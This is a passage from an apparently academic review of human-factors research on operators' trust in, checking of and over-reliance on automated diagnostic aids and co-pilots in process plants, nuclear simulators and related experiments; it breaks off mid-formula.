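When people choose between automatic and manual control of the pump, they consider both how much they trust the automation and how well they could run the pump themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee asked participants to rate both. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In another experiment in the same thesis, participants monitored the automation they distrusted more often, as Muir and Moray's participants had.

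Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into a step-by-step model:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence.

At each step, trust moves part of the way towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief.

Self-confidence follows the same rule, but is based on beliefs about manual control. The model also includes random variation. The operator switches to manual when the preference falls below −θ and returns to automatic only when it rises above +θ. The threshold θ represents the operator's reluctance to switch. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27.

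Suppose an operator using the automatic controller has trust of 0.8 and steady self-confidence of 0.6. A fault reduces belief in the controller to 0.2. Leaving out random variation, trust falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. The preference falls from 0.2 to −0.1, −0.25 and −0.325, so the operator takes over only at the third step. When the controller is repaired and belief returns to 0.8, trust rises towards 0.8 and the preference towards 0.2. Because the preference stays below 0.27, the operator remains on manual, even though their trust in the controller now exceeds their self-confidence. An operator can therefore be slow to stop using a faulty controller and slow to resume using it after it is repaired.

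Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser, in which faults sometimes affected the automatic controls and sometimes the manual ones. Most participants used automatic control for either all or none of a four-minute trial, a pattern that a switching threshold reproduces. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in reliance. However, Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data, so these figures measure how well it describes behaviour already observed.

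Other evidence for the subtraction rule is mixed. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes a small body of research in which trust and self-confidence together influenced whether people turned automation on, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. In Jieun Lee's second replication, participants whose trust exceeded their self-confidence ran the pump automatically for 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when self-confidence was higher. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

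The model also distinguishes automation that people can judge only by using it from automation whose output they can always see. An operator who has switched off a controller gets no new evidence that it has improved. A co-pilot's diagnoses stay on the screen even when the operator doesn't act on them, so the co-pilot can regain lost trust, provided the operator eventually learns which diagnoses were right.

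Yang and colleagues studied trust in advice by asking 75 adults to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. After choosing a picture, participants received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it, and lowered it further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A right recommendation raised trust more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. An operator who catches a bad diagnosis may therefore lose less trust in the co-pilot than one who acts on the same diagnosis. However, participants learned the correct answer after every trial, while a plant operator may wait days for maintenance to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

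### Counting the readings people open

Participants in AutoCAMS supervise the air supply of a simulated spacecraft cabin. The system automatically keeps quantities such as oxygen and pressure within limits, and participants have to notice and deal with faults while doing other tasks. When something fails, an automated aid raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis. Readings such as tank levels and flow rates stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so the computer can record which readings each person checked before accepting the diagnosis.

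Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this record in 2008 to measure complacency directly. For each fault they worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis completely, and calculated:

checking score = needed readings opened ÷ readings needed.

Suppose the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve and five readings are needed to confirm the leak and rule out other faults with the same symptoms. A participant who opens three of them before starting the repair scores 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. Also opening six unrelated readings would not change the score. The measure avoids the circular definition of complacency described earlier, because researchers can calculate it even when the aid is right and nothing goes wrong.

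In one experiment, 24 people used a diagnostic aid and checked its diagnoses less than full verification required. Late in the experiment the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about a fifth of them followed it. These participants had checked particularly little, but most of those who skipped readings still avoided the error. Insufficient checking is therefore much more common than the mistakes it can lead to, so a plant that counts only mistakes will underestimate how often operators check too little.

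Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of an automated aid for managing faults. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated carried out the repair once the participant agreed. All three improved performance and reduced workload compared with working without an aid. Participants who had used the most automated version had more trouble when they returned to managing faults by hand. Later researchers examined this effect in a meta-analysis on the degree of automation. Insufficient checking occurred with all three versions. Limiting a co-pilot to diagnosis may therefore keep operators in practice at repairs without improving how well they check the diagnosis.

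In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues followed people through 20 correct diagnoses and one or two failures. Trust dropped sharply after a failure, and failures changed behaviour more than successes did. The researchers also looked at which readings people had opened before following a wrong diagnosis. Some had skipped readings that would have exposed the error. Others had opened the contradictory readings and explained them away, or had looked at them without taking in what they meant. A participant in this last group could score 100 per cent for checking and still follow the wrong advice. Requiring operators to open five screens before pressing "accept" would not prevent that kind of error, because operators who make it have already looked at the evidence.

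### Training with a machine that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also tested a remedy, which was training in which the aid sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. They warned all participants that the aid could fail, but only half received this training. That half later checked more of the readings they needed, though still not all of them. Too few people in either half followed the wrong diagnosis to show how many such errors the training would prevent.

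The effect depends on the kind of failure people experience. In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again trained 24 people, but this time the aid sometimes failed to report a fault. Participants who experienced these misses in training later monitored the plant better for unannounced faults, and overlooked fewer of them, than participants who had only been warned. They had learned that the aid could miss faults, but they did not check its diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

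Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults or one that sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone worked with an aid that made both kinds of error. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have found an aid that misses faults more credible when it did report one, although the experiment did not establish that this was the reason. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test session, so a trust questionnaire at the end of a course would be a poor guide to how trainees will behave later.

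A plant that trains operators on a simulator should therefore include wrong diagnoses as well as missing alarms, and repeat the exercise. The failures should resemble those the co-pilot is likely to make. Operators need practice with a plausible wrong cause that agrees with four readings out of five, rather than an absurd one that is easy to programme.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed much of this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In their account, attention is limited, so a person with several tasks gives less of it to the one that a machine seems to be doing well. The size of the reduction depends on the machine's record, the person's attitude to automation, and how much else there is to do. The person then either samples fewer readings or looks at them without processing them fully. Because the machine is usually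 right, these omissions usually have no consequences, which makes further omissions easier. A failure draws attention back for a time. The same lapse of attention can lead a person to miss a fault that the machine has not reported (complacency) or to accept a wrong diagnosis (automation bias).

The account fits an early experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe. When participants had several tasks, those with constantly reliable automation were the worst at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. If trust alone caused people to neglect monitoring, they should have neglected it in both cases. The account is less successful at predicting how much any one person will check, because it includes personality, workload, experience and the machine's reliability with no estimate of how much each contributes.

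Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS training results are consistent with this, because participants improved but still did not check fully. The review also found both problems among experts, and found that bias can affect teams as well as individuals. A second person in the control room is therefore not an independent check if both people begin from the co-pilot's diagnosis.

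### Is it irrational to check less?

Moray later objected to the idea of complacency, arguing that if a machine is nearly always right, looking at something else may be the best use of an operator's time. Even someone who checked at the optimal rate would miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. So neither a missed failure nor a checking score of 60 per cent proves that an operator was careless.

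A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Checking a diagnosis takes time from other work and may delay the response. It is worthwhile if

chance the diagnosis is wrong × chance the check reveals this × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes three minutes, and the work left undone in that time costs $60 on average. Acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $20,000 in lost production, and a check catches 80 per cent of wrong diagnoses. If the co-pilot is wrong once in 100 times, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $20,000, or $160, and the operator should make it. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the saving is only $16, and the operator should spend the three minutes on the other work. But if a wrong diagnosis could cause $2 million of damage, a check is worth $1,600 even at the lower error rate.

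The same reasoning applies to each reading. If three of the five readings reveal nearly every wrong diagnosis and the other two take a long time to find, opening only those three may be the best policy. In the methanol tank, a trip can come within six minutes, so a three-minute check uses half the available time. An operator might do better to slow the pump first, which gains time whatever the cause, and then verify the diagnosis.

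The objection depends on the operator knowing how often the co-pilot is wrong, which operators learn only slowly from experience. After 100 correct diagnoses in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a co-pilot with that error rate would get all 100 right about one time in 20. At 3 per cent, each check in the example would save $480. Most operators will not see 100 diagnoses of the same serious fault in a career.

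An average error rate can also mislead. A co-pilot may be right 999 times in 1,000 because most faults are familiar, yet be wrong half the time on faults absent from its training data. Operators most need to check its advice on these unfamiliar faults, but those who have stopped checking on routine faults have no reason to start again. An operator who saves the three minutes by not checking may also not bear the loss, since a fire also injures people who had no say in that decision.

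The objection also doesn't apply to people who opened the contradictory readings but failed to take them in. They had already made the effort to check, so lapses of attention explain these cases better than a sensible decision to save effort.

The objection is stronger for the laboratory experiments. A student who follows a wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS harms nobody and has other tasks to attend to, so leaving two readings unopened may be reasonable. The experiments show that people check less than full verification requires, but they don't show that people check too little given what they stand to lose. In a plant, where losses can be much larger, the same behaviour would often be a mistake. Designers can make checking easier by putting the most informative readings beside the diagnosis, and some have tried interfaces that make people think before accepting advice.

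### From students to operators

Small simulations are good at isolating causes. If experimenters randomly assign people to two kinds of training and one group then checks more, the training is probably the reason. An observer in a control room can rarely be so sure, because operators who volunteer for more training may already be more cautious.

Laboratory error rates cannot predict how often operators will follow wrong advice. A participant may see 20 diagnoses in an afternoon, one of them wrong, while an operator may go months without seeing a wrong one. A three-hour session cannot reproduce the effect of those months on attention. But operators also know their plant. An engineer with 15 years on a unit may reject a diagnosis at once, knowing that the valve in question never sticks in summer, yet would score zero for checking because they opened nothing to verify it.

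Excluding participants from the analysis can also hide over-reliance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave 36 students an aid for sorting shapes, which in one condition was right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded four students who got more than half the difficult cases wrong when this aid misled them, judging that these students had not engaged with the task. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how efficiently people use advice, but a control-room manager would particularly want to know about those four students because they may have relied too heavily on the aid.

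Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (*Understanding Is Key*, 2018) tested the laboratory findings on experienced railway signallers in Britain, who supervised a system that sets routes for trains automatically. The researchers observed them for 90 minutes and asked about their trust. Laboratory studies had mostly found that reliability and competence matter most to trust, but among the signallers the strongest factor was whether they understood what the system was doing. The researchers suggest that reliability may matter less in a safety-critical workplace because every system there has to be reliable.

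The signallers also had more choices than the students at the pasteuriser. They rarely switched the automation off completely, but often blocked it on one stretch of track or set a route before it could. The system did not show which route it would choose next, so they had to predict it from experience. Some sat forward with a hand on the trackerball, watching one spot on the screen until it was time to step in.

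## Nuclear simulator studies of higher automation

The railway signallers could decide how much to leave to the machine, but in nuclear simulator studies researchers have set the degree of automation themselves and then watched what happened when something went wrong. Much of this work concerns the lumberjack effect, a pattern psychologists found mainly in laboratory tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it also holds for licensed control-room crews.

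### The lumberjack claim

The lumberjack effect is named after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload as long as the automation works. When it fails, people who had more automation should do worse than people who had less, because they have lost awareness of the situation.

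The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment, with manual work at the bottom, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking matched the results. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation raised the score, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no pattern.

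| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Workload while the automation worked | −0.24 |
| Performance after the automation stopped | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of +0.51 means the higher degree of automation had the better result in about three out of four comparisons, and a tau of −0.34 means it had the worse result in about two out of three. The awareness result was narrowly statistically significant, but the workload result just missed significance. Because the analysis used ranks, it shows how consistently people did worse after a failure, but not how much worse.

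The harm was most likely to appear when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For the methanol tank, this is the step from "the pressure controller has failed" to "switch the nitrogen valve to manual". Many co-pilots do both, so the finding would be important to their designers if it held in control rooms. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the 18 experiments used professional operators in realistic settings.

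### Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold for real crews. In a reply to another researcher, they had argued that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other. They tested this claim in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant as it appears from the control room.

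The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed crews carried out test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. Eight crews worked in each condition. At some point a valve failed to close, much as the relief valve had at Three Mile Island.

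Crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, though the result only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Workload and performance after the valve fault did not differ significantly between the conditions. The lumberjack model predicts that crews with more automation would be less aware of the plant and handle the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

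They had made the wider case in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which covered three other experiments. In one, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and use of the procedure system was optional.

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The experiment also tested displays that showed what the automation was doing. The researchers searched awareness scores, simulator logs, video and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases among 144, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected loss of performance was absent. Because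 the level of automation was always high, the experiment cannot show whether crews would have done better with less of it.

The remaining experiment, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to classify the degree of automation. Process experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how often and for how long controllers and protective systems acted, but they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula. In a laboratory task the experimenter decides what the machine does, whereas a real plant has hundreds of automatic devices. A co-pilot adds one more, so its effect on the total degree of automation may be hard to define.

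Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis and picked out four with more realistic work. As coded in the meta-analysis, none of the four showed a loss of awareness or worse performance after a failure, though not all of them measured both. Yet one of the four, Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots, is a standard example of the lumberjack pattern. The meta-analysis counted only the experiment's routine results, presumably because the failure category covered automation that stops altogether and leaves people to do the task by hand, which excluded misleading advice.

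### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the Halden experiment could not support such strong conclusions. Their most important objection is that the experiment tested a broken valve while the procedure system that helped the crews kept working. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers should have switched off the procedure system or made it suggest a wrong step. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable one might help more. The objection is valid. The experiment shows that more automation did not noticeably hurt crews who faced a plant fault with the system still working. This is useful because co-pilots are meant to help with plant faults, but it doesn't show what happens when the system itself goes wrong.

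The small number of crews is also a serious weakness, because the test may miss a real difference. Suppose higher automation delays the average crew by 20 seconds, and the delay varies between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. A simple comparison of eight crews with and without the automation would miss that delay more than half the time. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that researchers who claim no effect should report how large an effect they could have detected.

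The dispute about awareness is harder to settle. On the questionnaire, operators judged how important various plant readings were in the current situation. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. The first objection is right, so the experiment did not measure the kind of awareness that matters most in the first minutes of a fault. The second is weaker, because the crews worked under several conditions and their general knowledge would hardly have changed from one to the next. Jamieson and Skraaning also noted that scores on the questionnaire had varied with the scenario in other experiments.

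The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack model. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with higher automation, and the effect was statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because measured performance had not changed. Self-ratings do not prove that the crews performed worse, but Jamieson and Skraaning went too far when they wrote that their results "fail to provide any support" for the model.

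Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. This objection is correct but matters less, since neither side doubts that automation usually helps when it works.

The Halden result therefore does not refute the lumberjack effect, but it shows how little evidence there is for the effect among licensed crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. Until someone properly tests the effect in such crews, a plant owner has no good reason to assume either that a figure such as −0.34 applies to the control room or that experienced crews are immune.

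### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a wider exchange. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had rarely defined "automation failure", and that definitions could be too narrow or too broad. They used three aviation incidents to challenge narrow definitions and proposed a taxonomy of failures for designing experiments. Fifteen commentaries on the paper followed.

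MCAS shows why it is too narrow to define automation failure as a breakdown of the automation. It worked as specified, yet the pilots had to take over from it because it was counteracting their control inputs. A definition that includes any equipment fault would be too broad, because it would count a broken valve as an automation failure even if the automation detected the fault and gave the crew instructions for responding.

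Several commentators framed the problem differently. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows the automation's state, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task requires practised skill, applying rules or reasoning from knowledge. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed out that the idea of an automation failure becomes less useful as one defines the system more broadly. At Milford Haven, for example, one could locate the failure in the valve display, instrument maintenance or the company's decisions about the plant.

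Skraaning and Jamieson are right that the narrow definition leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. But even a wider definition would not cover the Halden experiment, because according to Wickens and colleagues, the procedure system neither broke down nor misled anyone.

An experiment on a co-pilot would need to separate three situations during a plant fault: the co-pilot gives correct advice, it has been switched off after long use, or it gives wrong advice or none. A crew might do better than an unaided one in the first situation and worse in the other two, and an average over all three would hide this difference.

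### Asking for consent or acting unless stopped

Another set of experiments compared management by consent, in which the automation waits for the operator's approval, with management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the operator stops it within a set time. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale described earlier, so the first is still a co-pilot, while the second is a system that acts by itself.

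Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, had novices carry out a simplified emergency procedure for the loss of all alternating-current power at a nuclear plant. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the NRC by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes the same experiment more fully. The 45 participants, recruited at a university, used a touchscreen simulator and worked once under each arrangement. The procedure had 25 steps, such as confirming the state of a valve, watching a gauge for a change or operating a control. The automation gave a wrong result on two of these steps. Participants also had to watch twelve other gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent.

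The overall NASA-TLX workload score was slightly higher when the automation acted by exception (25.4 out of 100) than when it acted by consent (22.2), although the researchers had expected it to be lower. The difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 7 points more workload by exception to about 1 point less, which rules out a large reduction but not a moderate increase. Time pressure was clearly higher by exception, at 28.1 compared with 19.1. Participants' ratings during the task also showed higher workload by exception overall, but not for the steps that involved watching a gauge.

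Watkins and colleagues suggest that participants had to keep track of the time left to object. When the automation needed their consent, participants could take another ten seconds to find an instrument, but when it worked by exception, it would proceed unless they objected in time. Both scores were low, however, and the participants were not responsible for a real reactor. Licensed operators might find the deadline less stressful because they know where the instruments are, or more stressful because they know what a wrong step could do.

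Participants responded faster when managing by exception, averaging 7.3 seconds versus 8.8 when managing by consent. Watkins and colleagues measured performance in this experiment only by response time, so their results do not show whether participants made better decisions or how many let the two wrong steps go through. Trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

In a further experiment, Watkins and colleagues did measure accuracy. Thirty-one novices worked through 45 steps in which the automation needed their consent to proceed, and it gave a wrong evaluation or suggestion on six of them. On 20 steps, the automation proposed a rate of change for the plant's power output, and participants had to reject any rate above 50 megawatts a minute. They got 97 per cent of these steps right, compared with 94 per cent of the 17 steps on which they checked the state of an instrument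 or control.

These scores need careful interpretation because most of the automation's output was correct. A person who accepted everything would have scored 90 per cent on the power steps and 88 per cent on the checking steps. Given the average scores, participants must have caught at least 73 per cent of the wrong power rates and at least 53 per cent of the wrong checks. The true figures may be higher, since some of their errors may have been rejections of correct advice. The gap is in the expected direction, because comparing a number with a fixed limit is easier than finding and reading an instrument.

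The report also gives figures for "automation dependence", which it defines as the share of steps on which a person followed the automation. But for checking and power changes, the formula also counts correct rejections, so the figures are identical to those for accuracy and do not measure over-reliance. To measure over-reliance, a plant should separately report how often operators accept wrong advice.

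Even when their workload was light, participants noticed only 58 per cent of the low readings on the twelve extra gauges. Operators do not necessarily use the time that automation frees to watch the rest of the plant.

### A simulated chemical plant in Idaho

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, that included a mode closely resembling a co-pilot. Participants ran a simplified plant that heated water, mixed it with an imaginary chemical and supplied two customers. They had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. The 16 participants were laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the experiment and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without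 a shutdown before the trials began.

Every participant used four modes. In manual mode, they did everything themselves. In the recommending mode, a message appeared when a reading began to drift. It proposed a correction, with buttons to confirm or disregard it, and estimated the time left. In the delegating mode, participants chose which sections of the plant to hand over. In automatic mode, the automation ran the whole plant unless participants took over a pump or valve.

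The researchers counted the seconds for which any reading was out of range in the minute after production resumed following a change in a customer's order, and in the minute after a pump fault.

| Mode | After a changed order | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 s | 5.8 s |
| Recommending | 6.7 s | 7.0 s |
| Delegating | 2.2 s | 11.9 s |
| Automatic | 1.0 s | 16.7 s |

The two columns show opposite trends, as the lumberjack model predicts. In both, the recommending mode's results were close to those of manual control, so it avoided most of the harm after a fault but gave little of the benefit in normal running.

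After a fault, a person already running a pump by hand only had to change its speed, while a person in automatic mode first had to take the pump out of automatic. This extra step, rather than slower detection, may account for a few of the eleven seconds between manual and automatic mode. The time out of range after a fault also fell with practice, from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, averaged over all modes.

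The study provides much weaker evidence about awareness. The simulation froze three times in each run, and participants answered questions about current readings and recent events. They scored almost full marks in every mode. Their average for current readings was lowest in manual mode, at 6.83 out of 7, compared with about 6.95 in the other modes. Le Blanc and colleagues noted that the question was easier when the plant was stable, because "nothing is out of range" was then the right answer. The average for recent events fell from 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode to 5.73 in automatic.

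Le Blanc and colleagues nevertheless concluded that more automation led to poorer awareness, but a difference of 0.08 points is too small to support that conclusion. Performance fell as the lumberjack model predicts, without clear evidence of the loss of awareness that is supposed to cause the decline. Participants may have been slower because they were watching the pumps less closely, and three pauses in twenty minutes would seldom have coincided with the moment when that mattered.

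### From systems that act to co-pilots that recommend

A co-pilot that recommends a step does the same analysis and makes the same choice as a system that also carries it out. If the meta-analysis is right about where the harm begins, it begins with the recommendation, before the step is carried out. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it, which can turn the person into a passive supervisor. An operator who has confirmed 200 correct recommendations may confirm the next one with little more thought than if the system had acted by itself.

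When an automatic controller stops, however, someone has to take over its work at once, perhaps after weeks without practice, whereas when a co-pilot stops, the ordinary controllers keep regulating the plant and the operator loses only the advice. The experiments on returning to manual control therefore apply mainly to systems that control the plant themselves. They can help predict how well operators would diagnose a fault after a co-pilot went offline, but not how often operators would follow a wrong diagnosis. The AutoCAMS experiments, in which people could check a diagnosis before accepting it, are a better guide to that.

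A recommendation also leaves the plant as it is until someone responds. This gives the operator time to check it, if the fault develops slowly enough and the designers set no deadline. If the co-pilot carries out its suggestion after 30 seconds without a response, the arrangement is management by exception. Waiting for consent is also risky, because a busy operator may not answer a correct and urgent recommendation. Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to faults that develop within seconds therefore still applies.

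Operators get more practice when they carry out a co-pilot's recommendations themselves. In Idaho's recommending mode, they pressed "confirm" and the automation made the adjustment. If a co-pilot only shows the recommended valve setting, the operator still has to find the right screen, move the valve and watch the pressure respond. This takes longer, but it keeps some of the skill the operator will need if the co-pilot goes offline.

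## Experiments with displays that show what automation is doing

To help operators judge whether a co-pilot's recommendation is right, designers usually make the system more transparent. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this approach with licensed crews in three full-scope nuclear simulator experiments. Transparent displays helped when they covered the automatic devices on individual pieces of equipment, but not when they covered a system that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what a co-pilot does.

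### Three experiments with nuclear crews

In the first two experiments, crews ran the plant themselves and dealt with faults. The automation consisted of local devices such as controllers, protections and interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met. On an ordinary display, an operator may see that a pump has stopped but not that an interlock stopped it. The transparent version showed automatic activity beside the relevant equipment, added screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and reported the automation's actions in verbal messages.

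van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, review these experiments with 16 other studies. When automation was transparent at the component level, crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations in the process, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex. Their self-rated awareness on SART improved only in the second experiment, where messages gave the cause of a failure as well as the equipment that had failed. SART partly measures workload, but workload also fell in the first experiment without any gain in awareness. The added information about causes is therefore a more likely reason for the improvement.

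In the third experiment, an automatic system took the plant through a cold start-up while the crew watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. Some crews had to infer its progress from the plant's readings. Others had two extra displays that showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and upcoming and past actions. The displays did not improve awareness, workload, self-rated performance or success in reaching the start-up's goals. Crews noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often when they had the displays.

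### Why the benefit may have disappeared

One possible reason is where the information appeared. In the first two experiments, much of it was next to a pump or valve that the operator was already looking at. In the third it was on separate displays, and reading them took time away from watching the plant, which fits the fall in checks and noticed deviations. If location is the reason, a co-pilot's reasons belong on the mimic beside the valve, not in a separate chat window. But the first two experiments had some separate screens too, so location is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

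The crews also had different jobs. An operator about to start a pump can immediately use the information that an interlock is blocking it. A crew watching an automatic start-up has no such decision to make, and they may take a list of steps completed on schedule as a sign that the plant needs no checking. That would be automation complacency, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of having more screens to read.

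A lack of reasons on the displays is a less convincing explanation. The displays in the third experiment mostly showed what the system had done and would do next, but crews in the first experiment performed better even though they were not told the causes of failures either. Chance could explain the missing benefit, since simulator studies can seldom recruit many crews. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in noticed deviations, because a rise was expected.

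A co-pilot shares features with both kinds of automation. It follows procedures across the whole plant and often has its own screen, like the system in the third experiment. However, its operator still runs the plant and has to decide whether to accept each recommendation. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to such systems, and their results justify it. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found more promising results in the six where people responded to a machine's proposals. However, most of the 17 used students or other non-experts, and about half concerned military tasks.

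### Three levels of transparency

Many of these studies use the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to the information a machine should display, with each level adding to the one before. A co-pilot's recommendation for the methanol tank might read as follows.

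| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal and the proposed action | "To stop the pressure falling, switch the nitrogen valve to manual and open it to 70 per cent." |
| 2 | The reasoning | "The pressure has fallen for three minutes, but the controller has left the valve 40 per cent open. The nitrogen supply is normal. The controller has probably failed." |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | "The pressure should start to rise within a minute. There is a 15 per cent chance that the valve is stuck. If so, the pressure will keep falling and you should slow the pump." |

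At level 1, the operator has to find all the evidence. Level 2 gives readings that the operator can check before acting. Level 3 also lets the operator check the diagnosis afterwards, because a pressure that is still falling after a minute is evidence against it. The 737 MAX pilots had almost none of this information about MCAS.

Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels of the model, sometimes within a single design. They also found that performance did not always improve from one level to the next and that the effects on awareness were small or absent, and they considered it premature to treat the model as validated. It remains a useful checklist for designers, but there is little evidence that a level 3 display makes operators safer than a level 2 display.

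### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency in several experiments on military planning. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and give each factor the weight stated on the screen. Rain or another hazard on the route may change a vehicle's figures. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses Plan B.

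The Recommender makes mistakes by leaving out a relevant hazard or miscalculating its effect. In the most transparent version, bar graphs show each vehicle's scores, with a symbol for every hazard included and the amount it added to or subtracted from the score. Participants can find errors by comparing the graphs with the map. Some errors are too small to change which vehicle is better, so participants should not reject a plan just because it contains an error.

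Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. Everyone saw the final scores, but only half saw how the Recommender had calculated them. Those who saw the calculation correctly accepted 94 per cent of good plans, compared with 88 per cent for the others, and took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide instead of 18. To count as correct, participants also had to judge whether the information behind the plan was accurate.

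The calculation prevented disuse of the less reliable Recommender. Without it, people accepted fewer good plans from the 65 per cent version than from the 90 per cent version, and with it they accepted about as many from both. The calculation showed no sign of helping people reject bad plans. With the 90 per cent version, people who saw it rejected 65 per cent of the bad plans and those who did not see it rejected 67 per cent. These rates are imprecise because each participant saw at most 12 bad plans from this version.

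Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found the same pattern when 131 students used a Recommender that was right on 75 per cent of missions. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with the full calculation. Acceptance of good plans rose from about 86 to 91 per cent, while rejection of bad plans hardly changed, from about 72 to 73 per cent. Over 100 missions, students with the full calculation accepted about four more of the 75 good plans, but still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones.

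The title's claim of better accuracy rests partly on a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

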